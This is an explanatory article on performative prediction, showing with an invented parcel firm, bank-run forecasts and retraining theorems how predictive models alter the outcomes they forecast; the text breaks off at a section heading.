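# When an AI's predictions change the behavior they predict inside organizations

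## How a prediction can change an organization

A performative prediction is a prediction that influences the outcome it is about, usually because someone acts on it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), which brought the term into machine learning, gives the example of a bank whose model estimates that a loan applicant is likely to default. The bank charges the applicant a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Predictions about people often have this kind of effect, and organizations make many of them, such as which patients will return to hospital, which pupils will drop out, which customers will cancel and which employees will resign.

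Forecasts of resignations are already in use. The University of Reading's *Tool predicting NHS staff resignations scoops top AI prize* (2026) describes a tool that the university's researchers built for the Royal Berkshire NHS Foundation Trust, an English hospital organization with about 7,500 staff. The tool estimates how likely each person is to resign and lists the factors behind the estimate, so that managers can step in early. It is therefore meant to make some of its own forecasts wrong. The announcement doesn't say how many resignations were prevented, so the example that follows uses an invented firm to trace the process.

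### One turn of the loop

Norwell is a parcel company with 2,000 employees and several years of personnel records. The records have one row per employee for each past year, showing time since the last promotion or pay rise, days absent, change in performance rating, commute length, LinkedIn activity, and whether the person had resigned by December. Dave Zielinski, writing for SHRM, a professional association for human-resources staff, lists much the same inputs for the commercial products.

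To train a model on these rows, a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers until its estimates match, as closely as possible, who left and who stayed. The trained model takes a current employee's details and returns a score, such as a 30 percent chance of resigning this year. Employees are unaffected until the model is deployed, meaning that its outputs start to affect decisions. Norwell deploys it by sending managers the names of everyone who scores 25 percent or more, with permission to offer a pay rise or a better shift.

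One hundred Norwell employees each have a predicted 30 percent chance of resigning. Their managers make the offers, which please some employees and make others suspicious, and 15 have resigned by December. Norwell is invented, so we can stipulate something no real firm could observe, that 30 would have resigned without the offers. The predictions were self-defeating, meaning that their use made the predicted outcome less likely. If the managers' attention had annoyed so many people that 45 resigned, the same predictions would have been self-fulfilling.

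Norwell then adds the year's results to its records as a hundred new rows, in which 15 percent of people resigned. In January it retrains the model, fitting it again on data produced while the previous version was in use. If the data don't show who received an offer and come mainly from last year, the new model will give similar people a score near 15 percent. That is below the threshold for an offer, so nobody makes them one, and 30 in a hundred leave. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works on the subject, includes among the known risks that a model retrained after successful prevention can underestimate the danger for people who may not get the same help.

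Keeping a record of the offers would fix part of the problem. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) suggest the equivalent for the bank, which is to take the interest rate into account when predicting default. They consider it harder to handle customers who rearrange their finances because they know a model is used to assess them.

This kind of cycle, in which a model's outputs shape the data that it or another model later learns from, is called a feedback loop. A firm can create one by following sensible advice. *Employee Turnover Prediction* (2025), which presents a deep-learning model for predicting turnover, suggests that HR departments can act on the employees likely to leave soon and that new observations may keep improving the trained model. A firm that does both trains the model on data that its own response to the predictions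 has helped shape.

### What makes a score good

Before deployment, Norwell will have tested its model on past records held out from training and checked its calibration and discrimination.

Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, 10 in 100 patients with an estimated risk of 10 percent have or develop the condition (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019, *Calibration*). Discrimination is how well a model ranks people who have the outcome above people who do not, and in this sense is unrelated to unfair treatment. It is usually measured by the AUC ("area under the curve"). For a model that predicts resignations, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen employee who resigned had a higher score than a randomly chosen employee who stayed. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

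A model can rank people well and still give them the wrong probabilities. Dividing every score by 100 leaves the ranking, and hence the AUC, unchanged. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate this with a model for ovarian tumors. Doctors who trusted the reduced scores would advise even a woman at extreme risk against advanced surgery. The 2019 paper gives a less artificial example, comparing two models of cardiovascular risk that researchers had tested on 2 million British patients. The AUCs were nearly equal, 0.771 and 0.776, but the model with the higher AUC overestimated risk. At the traditional threshold, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men for intervention, compared with 110 for the other model.

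Norwell's model passes both the calibration and ranking checks in January but seems to fail them in December. The hundred people with scores of 30 percent resigned at a rate of 15 percent, so calibration looks poor. Suppose that another 200 people scored 20 percent, too low to receive an offer, and resigned at the predicted rate. Then the higher-scoring group resigned less often than the lower-scoring one, so the ranking looks poor too. An auditor who saw only the scores and resignations would call the model bad, even though it helped to keep 15 people that year.

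Good scores in January would not have justified deployment either. Van Calster, Collins and their co-authors insist that calibration and discrimination are not enough to decide whether to use a model, because neither measure accounts for the consequences of acting on the model's mistakes.

### Four routes from a score to an outcome

A prediction changes an organization most visibly through the decisions people base on the score, such as Norwell's retention offer. An offer meant to keep people can make them more likely to leave. *The perils of proactive churn prevention using plan recommendations* (Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher, 2016) describes a randomized trial with South American cell phone users, 65,000 of them according to Columbia Business School. The company encouraged some customers to switch to the plan that would cost them least and left others alone. Over the next three months,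 10 percent of the customers who received the recommendation cancelled, compared with 6 percent of those left alone. The data supported two explanations, that the campaign had reduced customers' inertia and that it had drawn likely leavers' attention to their own past usage. The trial studied customers rather than employees, and it tested an offer, not a risk score. Still, a firm that doesn't test its offers can't know whether they reduce departures or increase them.

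A score can also change the behavior of the person it describes, once that person learns of it or guesses it. George LaRocque, an HR technology analyst whom Zielinski interviewed, describes an employee who moves in with a friend or relative during a hard stretch, adding 30 minutes to the commute. The model counts the longer commute as a warning sign. A manager without training in difficult conversations then confronts the employee and may force an unnecessary departure. Even an employee who had not thought of leaving now knows that the firm expects it. At Norwell, employees could learn the same thing from a misdirected email with the list attached, even if no manager ever made an offer.

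Colleagues may treat the person differently without deciding to. "A manager can never un-know that information," Helen Poitevin of the research firm Gartner told Zielinski. Another analyst, Ben Eubanks, worried that managers would pass over employees predicted to leave when offering training, even though opportunities to grow are a large part of why people stay loyal.

The best evidence that expectations can work this way involves human managers rather than algorithmic predictions. *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Glover, Pallais and Pariente, 2016) studied new cashiers in 34 French grocery stores. A computer program set the cashiers' shifts, so the manager each worked under on a given day was close to random. The researchers measured managers' bias with a timed sorting task that tests how readily a person associates North African names with incompetence. Minority cashiers,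 but not majority cashiers, were absent more often, scanned items more slowly and took longer between customers when they worked under more biased managers.

Minority cashiers did not report that the biased managers disliked them, so open hostility does not seem to be the reason. But they were less likely to remember those managers afterwards, which the researchers took as a sign that the managers had interacted with them less. Minority cashiers served 9 percent more customers than their majority colleagues on days with unbiased managers, and about the same number on average. The size of the effect does not carry over to Norwell, because the managers' expectations concerned a group and the outcome was performance rather than resignation. But a manager who expects someone to leave could plausibly harm that person's work in the same way, by spending less time on them.

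The last way a prediction can change an organization is through its records. If a manager eases out an employee whom the AI scored as likely to quit, and HR records a voluntary resignation, that record counts as confirmation of the score. If the employee gets a pay rise instead, "time since the last pay rise" resets to zero, and the next score falls whether or not the employee is any happier. For this reason, *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) separates changes in a person's real characteristics from changes in the recorded ones. It also describes decisions that determine which records exist. For example, a hiring algorithm receives information about the skills of only those candidates whom the firm hired.

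Such loops can also make the data more accurate. In one simulation by Pagan and colleagues, a recommender system starts with records that understate one group's interest in a video. The understatement disappears as the system makes recommendations and logs the responses.

All four routes can operate at once, and they can have opposing effects. For example, a pay rise may encourage an employee to stay while a manager's coolness pushes them to leave, and the resignation figures will show only the net result.

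### Errors, drift and gaming

Norwell expected 30 resignations and got 15. The offers are the true explanation, by stipulation, but a real firm would have to consider others.

The model might simply have been wrong. Perhaps it had picked up accidental patterns in the old records, and only 15 of the hundred were ever going to leave. *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), uses a distinction from the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani that helps here. Public predictions can alter events, while private ones have no causal power. If Norwell had kept its scores private, none of their mistakes would have been performative. A performative prediction can also turn out right, as when a score drives out the person it flagged.

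Conditions outside the organization may instead have changed. If a rival closes its depot, for example, there are fewer jobs to go to, and half of the employees expected to leave might stay. Drift is change over time in the process that generates the data, and Fybish and Susnjak divide it by source. An ageing population changes a hospital's data whatever software the hospital runs. Drift is performative only when it comes from deploying the model itself.

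Firms can easily confuse the effects of a model with those of outside events. Matthew Stevenson of the consultancy Mercer pointed out to Zielinski that many HR datasets contain nothing about competitors, market pay or unemployment. A firm with such data may well credit its own model with the effects of a closed depot. The mistake matters because retraining can adjust for the closure, which a new model won't affect. When the model itself causes the change, each new version may change the data again.

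Employees may also game the prediction. Suppose they hear that an active LinkedIn profile leads to a pay rise. Fifty of the hundred people on the list never meant to leave and updated their profiles to get on it. The other fifty resign at the expected 30 percent rate whether or not they receive offers, so again 15 people leave. Researchers call the study of this behavior strategic classification. Perdomo and colleagues treat it as a special case of performative prediction, in which people deliberately change their data in response to the model to get a better decision. Some deliberate changes, however, are real improvements. Pagan and colleagues contrast applicants who become better prepared for college with applicants who only train for the admission test. Much performativity also involves no strategy. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of drivers who all take the route that a navigation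 system predicts to be fastest, and so congest it.

The totals alone don't show which of these explanations is right. Norwell could learn more by hiding the scores of a randomly chosen half of its staff from their managers. If 30 percent of high scorers resigned in the hidden half and 15 percent in the other half, the managers' use of the scores caused the difference. If 15 percent of high scorers resigned in both halves, the cause would be error, drift or gaming. A burst of profile activity just after the rule became known would suggest gaming.

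### From economic forecasts to machine learning

The problem is much older than AI. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any economic forecast published with enough authority would cause activity that changed the outcome. He concluded, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, that theory and statistics alone could never make economic forecasting possible. In a 1948 essay, the sociologist Robert Merton gave the phenomenon its most familiar name, the self-fulfilling prophecy. Six years later Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied to Morgenstern that if the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps, at least one forecast will still be correct after people have reacted to it.

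Machine learning researchers paid little attention to any of this. Their standard theory assumed that data come from a fixed process that models don't affect, and when the data shifted in practice, engineers retrained their models. In a paper that first appeared in 2020, Perdomo and colleagues instead let the data depend on the deployed model and asked when repeated retraining would converge. Morgenstern had considered a single public forecast for a whole economy, whereas a machine-learning model makes a separate prediction for each person, and an organization can act on every one.

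## Self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions

A self-fulfilling prediction makes the predicted outcome more likely than it would have been without the prediction, and a self-defeating one makes it less likely. Either kind may turn out to be right or wrong. If Norwell's managers respond clumsily to the scores and raise resignations from 30 in a hundred to 45, the scores are self-fulfilling, even though most of the people scored stay.

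Whether a probability forecast is self-fulfilling or self-defeating also depends on which outcome we take it to be about. Suppose a newspaper puts the chance of a bank run at 10 percent, and the news calms depositors enough to lower the chance from 30 percent to 10, which makes the forecast accurate. The forecast is self-defeating if we take it as predicting a run, but self-fulfilling if we take it as giving a 90 percent chance of no run.

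### Merton's bank

*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) explains the idea with an invented bank. In 1932 the Last National Bank is solvent, but factory workers queue to withdraw their money days before payday because they have heard that it can't pay its depositors. The growing queues frighten others into doing the same, and soon the bank really can't pay.

In Merton's definition, a self-fulfilling prophecy begins with "a false definition of the situation", a mistaken belief about how things stand. The belief changes how people behave, and their behavior makes the belief true. He discussed the opposite case, which he called the "suicidal prophecy", only in a footnote.

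Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as starting from a false belief because he wanted to explain how prejudice survives evidence. In his main example, white trade unionists excluded Black workers on the ground that they were strikebreakers. After the First World War, thousands of Black workers who were unemployed and barred from the unions took jobs with employers whose workers were on strike. The unionists then cited the strikebreaking as an observed fact. Merton's evidence that the exclusion came first was that Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared from industries where the unions had since admitted Black workers.

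He doubted that telling people the truth would break such a circle, but believed that changing institutions could. American bank suspensions averaged 635 a year in the 1920s and 2,276 a year in the four years around the 1929 crash. In the twelve years after the government introduced deposit insurance and other banking laws, they averaged 28 a year. That comparison can't separate the effect of the insurance from that of the other laws or the economic recovery, but insurance should help because depositors who will get their money back even if their bank fails have little reason to act on a rumor.

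### A definition without the false belief

Merton's requirement that the prediction be false at first fits rumors better than statistical forecasts. In his example, the rumor that a bank was insolvent was false when it began. A forecast that an employee has a 30 percent chance of resigning by December is a claim about the future. It may be a fair estimate and still change what happens.

King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, therefore drop the requirement. On their account, a prediction is self-fulfilling if someone finds it credible enough to use, and that use brings about the predicted outcome by affecting a system sensitive to it. They illustrate this with an experiment that Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson described in 1968. The researchers told teachers at an elementary school that a test had identified pupils who were about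 to make remarkable intellectual gains. They had actually picked about a fifth of the school's pupils at random. Eight months later, those pupils' IQ scores had risen significantly more than their classmates'. The teachers had believed the prediction and presumably treated the pupils differently, and the pupils had responded. King and Mertens point to a later review that warns against overstating the size of such effects.

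A prediction can also come true through the way people measure the outcome. A teacher who expects a pupil to do well may mark the pupil's essays more generously. The teacher has almost no room to do this if the prediction is that the pupil will answer at least forty questions correctly on a fifty-question multiple-choice test.

Merton's definition and the definitions based on likelihood and cause classify some cases differently. A pupil might succeed because a hopeful teacher set harder work, but would otherwise have found another source of motivation and succeeded anyway. King and Mertens count the teacher's prediction as self-fulfilling because it brought about the success. They call it "operative", and reserve "transformative" for predictions without which the outcome would not have happened. Merton would not count it, because the belief was never false. It also fails the likelihood test,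 because the pupil was no more likely to succeed with the prediction than without it. The Norwell employee's risk of resigning rises from 30 to 45 percent, but the employee stays. That score passes the likelihood test but fails the other two, because the employee never resigned.

The likelihood test is usually more practical for an organization. Norwell can hide some of its scores from managers to estimate how many extra resignations the scores caused, but it can hardly find out which of the people who left would have left anyway.

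### Can a public forecast be right?

Self-defeating forecasts show Morgenstern's objection to public forecasts most clearly. Suppose the manager of an office canteen posts a forecast each morning of the share of staff who will come to lunch, and the staff hate queues. If the manager forecasts 30 percent, 70 percent come, and if the manager corrects the forecast to 70 percent, only 30 percent come. Each time the manager adjusts the forecast for the staff's reaction, the staff react to the new forecast, so the adjustments never end.

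A forecast that is still correct after people have reacted to it is a fixed point. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon proved in 1954 that such forecasts are possible, and the canteen has one. If the forecast on the notice is 50 percent, 50 percent come.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a simple version of the proof. Let p be the announced figure and f(p) the outcome that follows, both between 0 and 1. If the announcement is 0, the outcome can't be lower than announced, and if it is 1, the outcome can't be higher. So f(p) − p is zero or positive when p is 0, and zero or negative when p is 1. If f is continuous, meaning that the outcome never jumps when the announcement changes slightly, then f(p) − p must be zero for some p, and announcing that p gives a correct forecast.

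The proof holds whichever way people react. Simon was writing about election polls, and a correct poll can exist whether polls move voters toward the leading party or toward the trailing one. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, call the first the bandwagon effect and the second the underdog effect.

The correct figure exists, but only someone who knows how the staff react can work it out. The canteen manager never reaches it just by correcting each failed prediction. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, complained that the philosopher Roger Buck had made a "tempting mistake" about the result by supposing that a forecaster who keeps correcting falsified predictions eventually catches up with the public.

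Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster needs to know the whole function f, including how far people will believe the forecast, because the correct forecast depends on how much they believe it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a model of a whole economy under uncertainty and found that, unless the forecast draws on a very narrow class of data, a statistically correct one may not exist.

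Organizations often break the continuity assumption by acting only on scores above a threshold. Norwell makes offers only to people who score 25 percent or more, and the offers cut resignations among the hundred employees from 30 percent to 15. Any score under 25 is therefore too low, since without offers 30 percent resign, and any score from 25 up is too high, since with offers only 15 percent do. No score is accurate because the resignation rate drops at the threshold from above the diagonal, where score and outcome are equal, to below it.

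Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, showed that forecasters can handle such jumps by choosing among forecasts at random. These forecasts can match outcomes on average however abruptly people react, and a computer can find them efficiently from data. Norwell could give two in three of these employees a score of 24.9 percent and the rest a score of 25. Then 30 percent of the first group leave, 15 percent of the second, and 25 percent overall, almost exactly as forecast. But an auditor who looked at the two scores separately would find both wrong. The guarantees Perdomo works out apply to checks that vary smoothly with the forecast, and these can't distinguish 24.9 from 25.

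### Three correct forecasts of one bank run

When people want to do what everyone else does, there may be several correct forecasts. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI publishes the chance of a run on a certain bank. Readers consult it before deciding whether to withdraw their money. If the published chance is p, the actual chance is

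f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The forecast is correct when f(p) equals p, which requires the product of the three brackets to be zero. That happens at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The newspaper would be right to announce a 10 percent chance of a run, or 60 percent, or 90 percent. (Oesterheld and colleagues call all three self-fulfilling, using the word for any fixed point.)

Suppose the newspaper starts at 50 percent. The brackets are then 0.4, −0.1 and −0.4, their product is 0.016, and 1.5 times that is 0.024, so the actual chance is 47.6 percent. If the newspaper can work this out and publishes the corrected figure the next day, depositors relax a little more, and the chance falls again. If it starts at 70 percent, the corrections raise the figure instead.

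| Announcement | Starting at 50% | Starting at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 50.0% | 70.0% |
| 2nd | 47.6% | 71.8% |
| 3rd | 44.6% | 73.8% |
| 6th | 31.7% | 80.3% |
| 11th | 11.6% | 88.0% |

Forecasts that start below 60 percent move toward 10, and those that start above it move toward 90. This happens because the slope of f is about 1.2 near 60 percent, so each correction leaves the forecast about 1.2 times as far from 60 as before. The slope is 0.4 near 10 percent and 0.64 near 90 percent, so each correction there shrinks the remaining gap. A newspaper that announced exactly 60 percent would be right and could stay there, but even a tiny error would send its later forecasts toward 10 or 90.

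The newspaper compared its forecast with what followed and corrected it until the two agreed, which is all we normally ask of a forecaster. Yet whether the bank would probably survive or probably fail depended on the first number the newspaper happened to print.

A stricter measure of accuracy, such as squared error, would not settle which forecast to give. If a run counts as 1 and no run as 0, a correct forecast of p has an expected squared error of p(1 − p). This is 0.24 at 60 percent but 0.09 at both 10 and 90 percent. A forecaster rewarded for accuracy alone would therefore avoid 60 percent but could choose either of the others, even though the bank is fairly safe at 10 percent and nearly doomed at 90. In a worse case, which Perdomo proved possible, a forecaster's predictions match outcomes perfectly but explain none of the variation in them, even though other predictions would have had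 a much smaller error.

In this example, accuracy hardly restricts what the newspaper can print. Whatever figure it prints, from 0 to 100 percent, the actual chance ends up within 8.1 percentage points of it. This result comes from the invented formula, and a real forecaster would have less freedom if people responded less strongly to the forecast. For example, if changing the forecast always moved the outcome by at most half as much, only one forecast would be correct.

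### Living up to a wrong score

Bauer and Gill (2023), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, measured such a response in people who learned an algorithm's prediction about themselves. They recruited 566 participants online to play the borrower in a game for real money. An investor had 10 units, each worth 10 cents, and could keep them or hand them to the borrower. If handed over, the units tripled, and the borrower decided how many of the 30 to return, with no penalty for returning none.

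The borrowers had first filled in a questionnaire. A machine-learning model used 12 of their answers to predict whether each person would return more than 10 units, the point at which the investor gains by trusting them. The model was right for 63 percent of the people in its test data.

One group, the baseline, played without hearing of any prediction. The other four groups differed in whether the prediction came from the algorithm or from human experts, and in whether the investor had seen it. Borrowers in these groups said how much they would return under each possible prediction before learning which one was theirs, and their answer for the real one determined the payments. Bauer and Gill could therefore study responses to wrong scores without lying to anyone. The table gives the results for the baseline and the algorithm.

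| What the borrower learned | Average repayment (of 30 units) |
|---|---|
| No prediction | 12.15 |
| Algorithm predicts more than 10, investor knew | 13.45 |
| Algorithm predicts more than 10, investor did not know | 13.22 |
| Algorithm predicts 10 or less, investor did not know | 10.45 |
| Algorithm predicts 10 or less, investor knew | 9.13 |

When the investor knew the prediction, a favorable one raised repayments by 10.7 percent and an unfavorable one lowered them by 24.9 percent. Most of this effect remained when the investor didn't know the prediction, so learning the score was enough to change borrowers' behavior. Bauer and Gill suggest that the score works as an anchor, a first number from which people adjust too little when they estimate what others expect. Borrowers also had an excuse to repay less when the investor had seen an unfavorable prediction and invested anyway, since they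 could tell themselves that the investor didn't expect much back. Borrowers in that position thought the investor expected 5.79 units, compared with 12.56 in the baseline. But they reported these beliefs after choosing their repayments, so some of the beliefs may be justifications rather than causes.

The effect came mainly from wrong scores, which Bauer and Gill identified using a separate survey question about returning favors. Borrowers whose answers marked them as inclined to repay returned 13.73 units on average in the baseline, but only 9.49 when the algorithm predicted that they would not repay and the investor knew of the prediction. Those inclined not to repay returned 9.41 units in the baseline and 12.46 when the algorithm predicted that they would repay. Both averages crossed the 10-unit line in the direction of the wrong prediction. Correct scores made no significant difference.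 The survey answers matched the behavior of only 63.4 percent of the baseline group, so some of the "wrong" scores were probably right.

The human experts were researchers in psychology, economics and information systems. Bauer and Gill built a simple rule that reproduced the researchers' judgments and told borrowers that experts had set the rule. When the investor had overridden an unfavorable prediction, borrowers moved toward the algorithm's score but not toward the experts' score. Bauer and Gill attribute this difference to how borrowers explained the investor's decision to themselves. The rest of the effect also occurred with the experts' scores.

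Borrowers earned an average of $3.26 for ten minutes' work, and they answered for both predictions one after the other, which may have led them to exaggerate the contrast. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to what a loan applicant or a new employee would do. But the direction of the effect raises a concern about rules that require organizations to tell people their scores. These rules are partly meant to let people challenge mistaken scores, and here the people with mistaken scores were the ones who changed their behavior to match them.

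### No error signal

King and Mertens argue that self-fulfilling predictions are especially hard to correct because they remove the evidence that something has gone wrong. They imagine a city whose new software predicts where crime will be high, but an unnoticed bug makes the predictions essentially random. Captain Deployment sends extra officers to the predicted places, where they record more crime than they otherwise would. At the end of the month, the records roughly match the predictions, which hides the bug. Captain Rotation uses the same predictions only to share out the difficult shifts fairly, without changing how many officers go where. Her records don't match the predictions, so she starts looking for the fault. Captain Avoidance keeps her officers away from the predicted places to spare them stress. They record little crime there, so she too learns that something is wrong.

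All three captains received worthless forecasts, but only the one who made them come true has no reason to investigate. After a good month, she may trust the software more and rely on it more in the next. King and Mertens call this a credibility feedback loop. This can happen without retraining, because her confidence in the predictions can grow while they stay the same.

Nobody is likely to take responsibility for the result either. The data scientists can say they only made forecasts, and the captain can say she only acted on them. Neither meant to raise the recorded crime rate, and nobody asks them to explain the outcome because it was expected. King and Mertens quote management advice to keep statistics experts separate from the managers who use their results. That separation makes it even less likely that anyone will see the whole process. In medicine, acting on a prediction can make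 it impossible to check. If doctors withdraw life support because a coma patient's prognosis is poor, the patient's death can't show whether the prognosis was right.

The argument holds only when the outcome is close to the forecast. If Norwell's managers drive resignations from 30 percent to 45 percent, the scores are self-fulfilling, but anyone who compares them with the results will see a large error. The effect of the newspaper announcing a 70 percent chance of a run is much harder to detect, because the actual chance is 71.8 percent. It would take about 2,600 similar banks before a gap that small exceeded twice the sampling error.

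An error signal can also mislead. King and Mertens treat the mismatch between a self-defeating prediction and the outcome as a chance to notice a mistake, but Norwell's mismatch occurred because the offers had worked.

A simpler objection is that a prediction that came true was not mistaken. This doesn't apply to Merton's example, because the rumor was about the state of the bank on Wednesday morning and was false then, whatever happened later. King and Mertens accept that the prediction was true, but see the error as treating something as independent of your own actions when it isn't. Captain Deployment falsely believed that the predicted places had more crime than others and therefore deserved more officers. The records agreed with the forecasts only because she had acted on that belief. To expose the mistake, she would have to leave some predicted places with their usual patrols and compare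 the results. King and Mertens concede that a controlled study of this kind would work, but say that practical decisions often can't wait for one.

The objection succeeds against one kind of forecaster. Suppose the newspaper knows exactly how its readers will react and correctly works out that 90 percent is a fixed point, meaning that if it prints a 90 percent chance of the bank failing, the chance will be 90 percent. The printed forecast is then accurate and accounts for the newspaper's own influence, so there is no error for a signal to reveal. But a forecast of 10 percent would have been just as accurate, and the bank would probably have survived.

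## When retraining settles down

The newspaper that chose among three correct forecasts knew exactly how its readers would react. Organizations rarely know that much, and usually just retrain their models on newer data. Perdomo and colleagues worked out under what conditions retraining stops changing the model, and how good the model is at that point.

### What a model does to its own data

Perdomo and colleagues write θ for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. D(θ) stands for the data that result from deploying the model θ, both people's recorded details and their outcomes. They call D the distribution map. It can represent retention offers, gaming or any other reaction to the model. The organization normally doesn't know D, so Norwell can only deploy a model and see who resigns.

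A loss function, ℓ(z; θ), measures the error of model θ on a single record z. A common choice is the squared difference between forecast and outcome. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over records z from D(θ)

The model appears twice because it determines both the forecasts and the data used to test them. "Best model" can therefore mean two things. A performatively stable model is the best fit to the data its own use produces, so retraining on that data leaves it unchanged. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of any model.

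Perdomo and colleagues show that the stable and optimal models can differ, using a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. A feature X is either 1 or −1. The model forecasts heads with probability ½ + θX, while the true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is the bias the coin would have anyway and ε is how strongly the forecast adds to it. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε), and the optimal model has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). The table shows the case X = 1 with μ and ε both set to 0.2. When X = −1, the same figures apply to tails.

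| Model | θ | Forecast of heads | Actual chance of heads | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted before any deployment | 0.200 | 70.0% | 74.0% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.250 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

The optimal model is overconfident, but it has the smallest error because its exaggerated forecasts make the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering and distinguish it from learning, which means fitting the data as they currently are.

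Someone who had deployed the stable model would see no reason to switch, because on the data that model produces, its error is 0.188 and the optimal model's is 0.194. The optimal model does better only after it is deployed and the coin's bias shifts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason. An organization can check that a model is stable by refitting it once on current data. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that checking that a model is optimal would require knowing how every other model would perform on the data its own deployment would produce.

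### Why retraining converges

Whether retraining reaches a stable model depends mainly on sensitivity, which is how far the data shift when the deployed model changes by a given amount. D has sensitivity ε if the distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) is never more than ε times the distance between θ and θ′. Perdomo and colleagues measure the distance between two sets of data as the least work needed to turn one into the other, as if moving piles of earth. The ε in the coin example's formula is this sensitivity.

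The theorem also uses two properties of the loss. Smoothness, β, is the most that a record's pull on the model's parameters during training can change when the record changes by one unit. Strong convexity, γ, is how sharply the loss curves upward around the best fit. If ε is smaller than γ/β, repeated retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point.

The proof compares two models that differ by one unit, before and after a round of retraining. The data they produce differ by at most ε, so the gradients of the loss differ by at most εβ. Because the loss curves upward at a rate of at least γ, the retrained models differ by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is below 1, retraining always brings two models closer together. Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that there is exactly one stable model and that repeated retraining approaches it from any starting point. With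 a ratio of one half, ten rounds shrink the distance to the stable model by a factor of about a thousand.

Retraining can fail to settle if any of the conditions is missing. Suppose a model has one parameter, between −1 and 1, and a loss proportional to the outcome times the parameter. This loss has no curvature, so the best fit lies at one end of the range. If the outcome is ε times the deployed parameter, zero is the only stable value, but retraining from any other value jumps between 1 and −1 forever, no matter how small ε is.

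Jumps in people's response cause the same problem. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, the forecast is a number between 0 and 1 and the loss is squared error. The outcome is 0 when the forecast is at least ½, and 1 when it is lower. A forecast of 1 produces an outcome of 0, so the retrained model forecasts 0, which produces an outcome of 1. The forecasts alternate between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable model exists. The optimal forecast is ½, although it is always off by ½. Norwell's threshold for offers has the same effect.

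Organizations commonly use such thresholds. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite public schools in Wisconsin, where a prediction below a cutoff triggers extra help and pupils' chance of graduating jumps at that cutoff. The theorem doesn't cover organizations that use cutoffs this way, because the sensitivity at a jump isn't finite.

When the theorem does apply, the stable model is also within 2Lε/γ of the optimal one, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change as a record changes. For the coin, this bound is 0.4, although the actual gap between 0.25 and 0.333 is only about 0.08. A bound of 0.4 is not very informative when θ can range only from 0 to 1. The bound becomes useful when the model has little effect on the data, but an organization needs it least in that case.

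An organization also can't read ε directly from its personnel files. Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on real credit records, but they simulated the borrowers' reactions with a formula. Their theorem identifies what an organization needs to measure, but it doesn't show that any particular organization is below the limit.

### A baseline plus feedback

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies what happens when a model's influence is strong. He assumes that part of every outcome doesn't depend on the model. His example is the time people spend watching a video, which depends partly on how good the video is and partly on how prominently the platform displays it, and the platform displays most prominently the videos that it predicts people will watch. Hardt calls the independent part the stable signal. The average outcome is this signal plus β times the forecast. (His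 β measures the strength of the feedback and is unrelated to the smoothness β in the convergence theorem.)

Suppose that 10 percent of Norwell's staff resigned each year before it had a model, and that afterwards

resignation rate = 10% + β × forecast.

If β is 0.5, each two-point increase in the forecast raises the resignation rate by one point, perhaps because managers neglect people they expect to lose. If β is −0.5, the same increase lowers the rate by one point, because managers make offers that persuade people to stay. Norwell retrains the model each year on the latest year's results alone, so each forecast equals the previous year's resignation rate.

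| Forecast | β = 0.5 | β = −0.5 | β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 2nd | 15.0% | 5.0% | 22.0% |
| 3rd | 17.5% | 7.5% | 36.4% |
| 4th | 18.8% | 6.3% | 53.7% |
| 5th | 19.4% | 6.9% | 74.4% |
| 6th | 19.7% | 6.6% | 99.3% |
| Settles at | 20.0% | 6.7% | never |

The stable forecast is the baseline divided by 1 − β, which gives 20 percent for β = 0.5 and 6.7 percent for β = −0.5. The forecast approaches this value from one side when feedback is self-fulfilling, and overshoots and corrects when it is self-defeating. Both stable forecasts are accurate, even though the 20 percent forecast causes half of the resignations it predicts.

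With β at 1.2, each retraining makes the forecast's error larger. The seventh forecast would be 129 percent, but Norwell can't lose more people than it has, so the formula must break down before then. Hardt also proves his results for a version that applies the same rule to log-odds, a rescaling of probability that keeps every forecast between 0 and 100 percent.

### What a penalty buys

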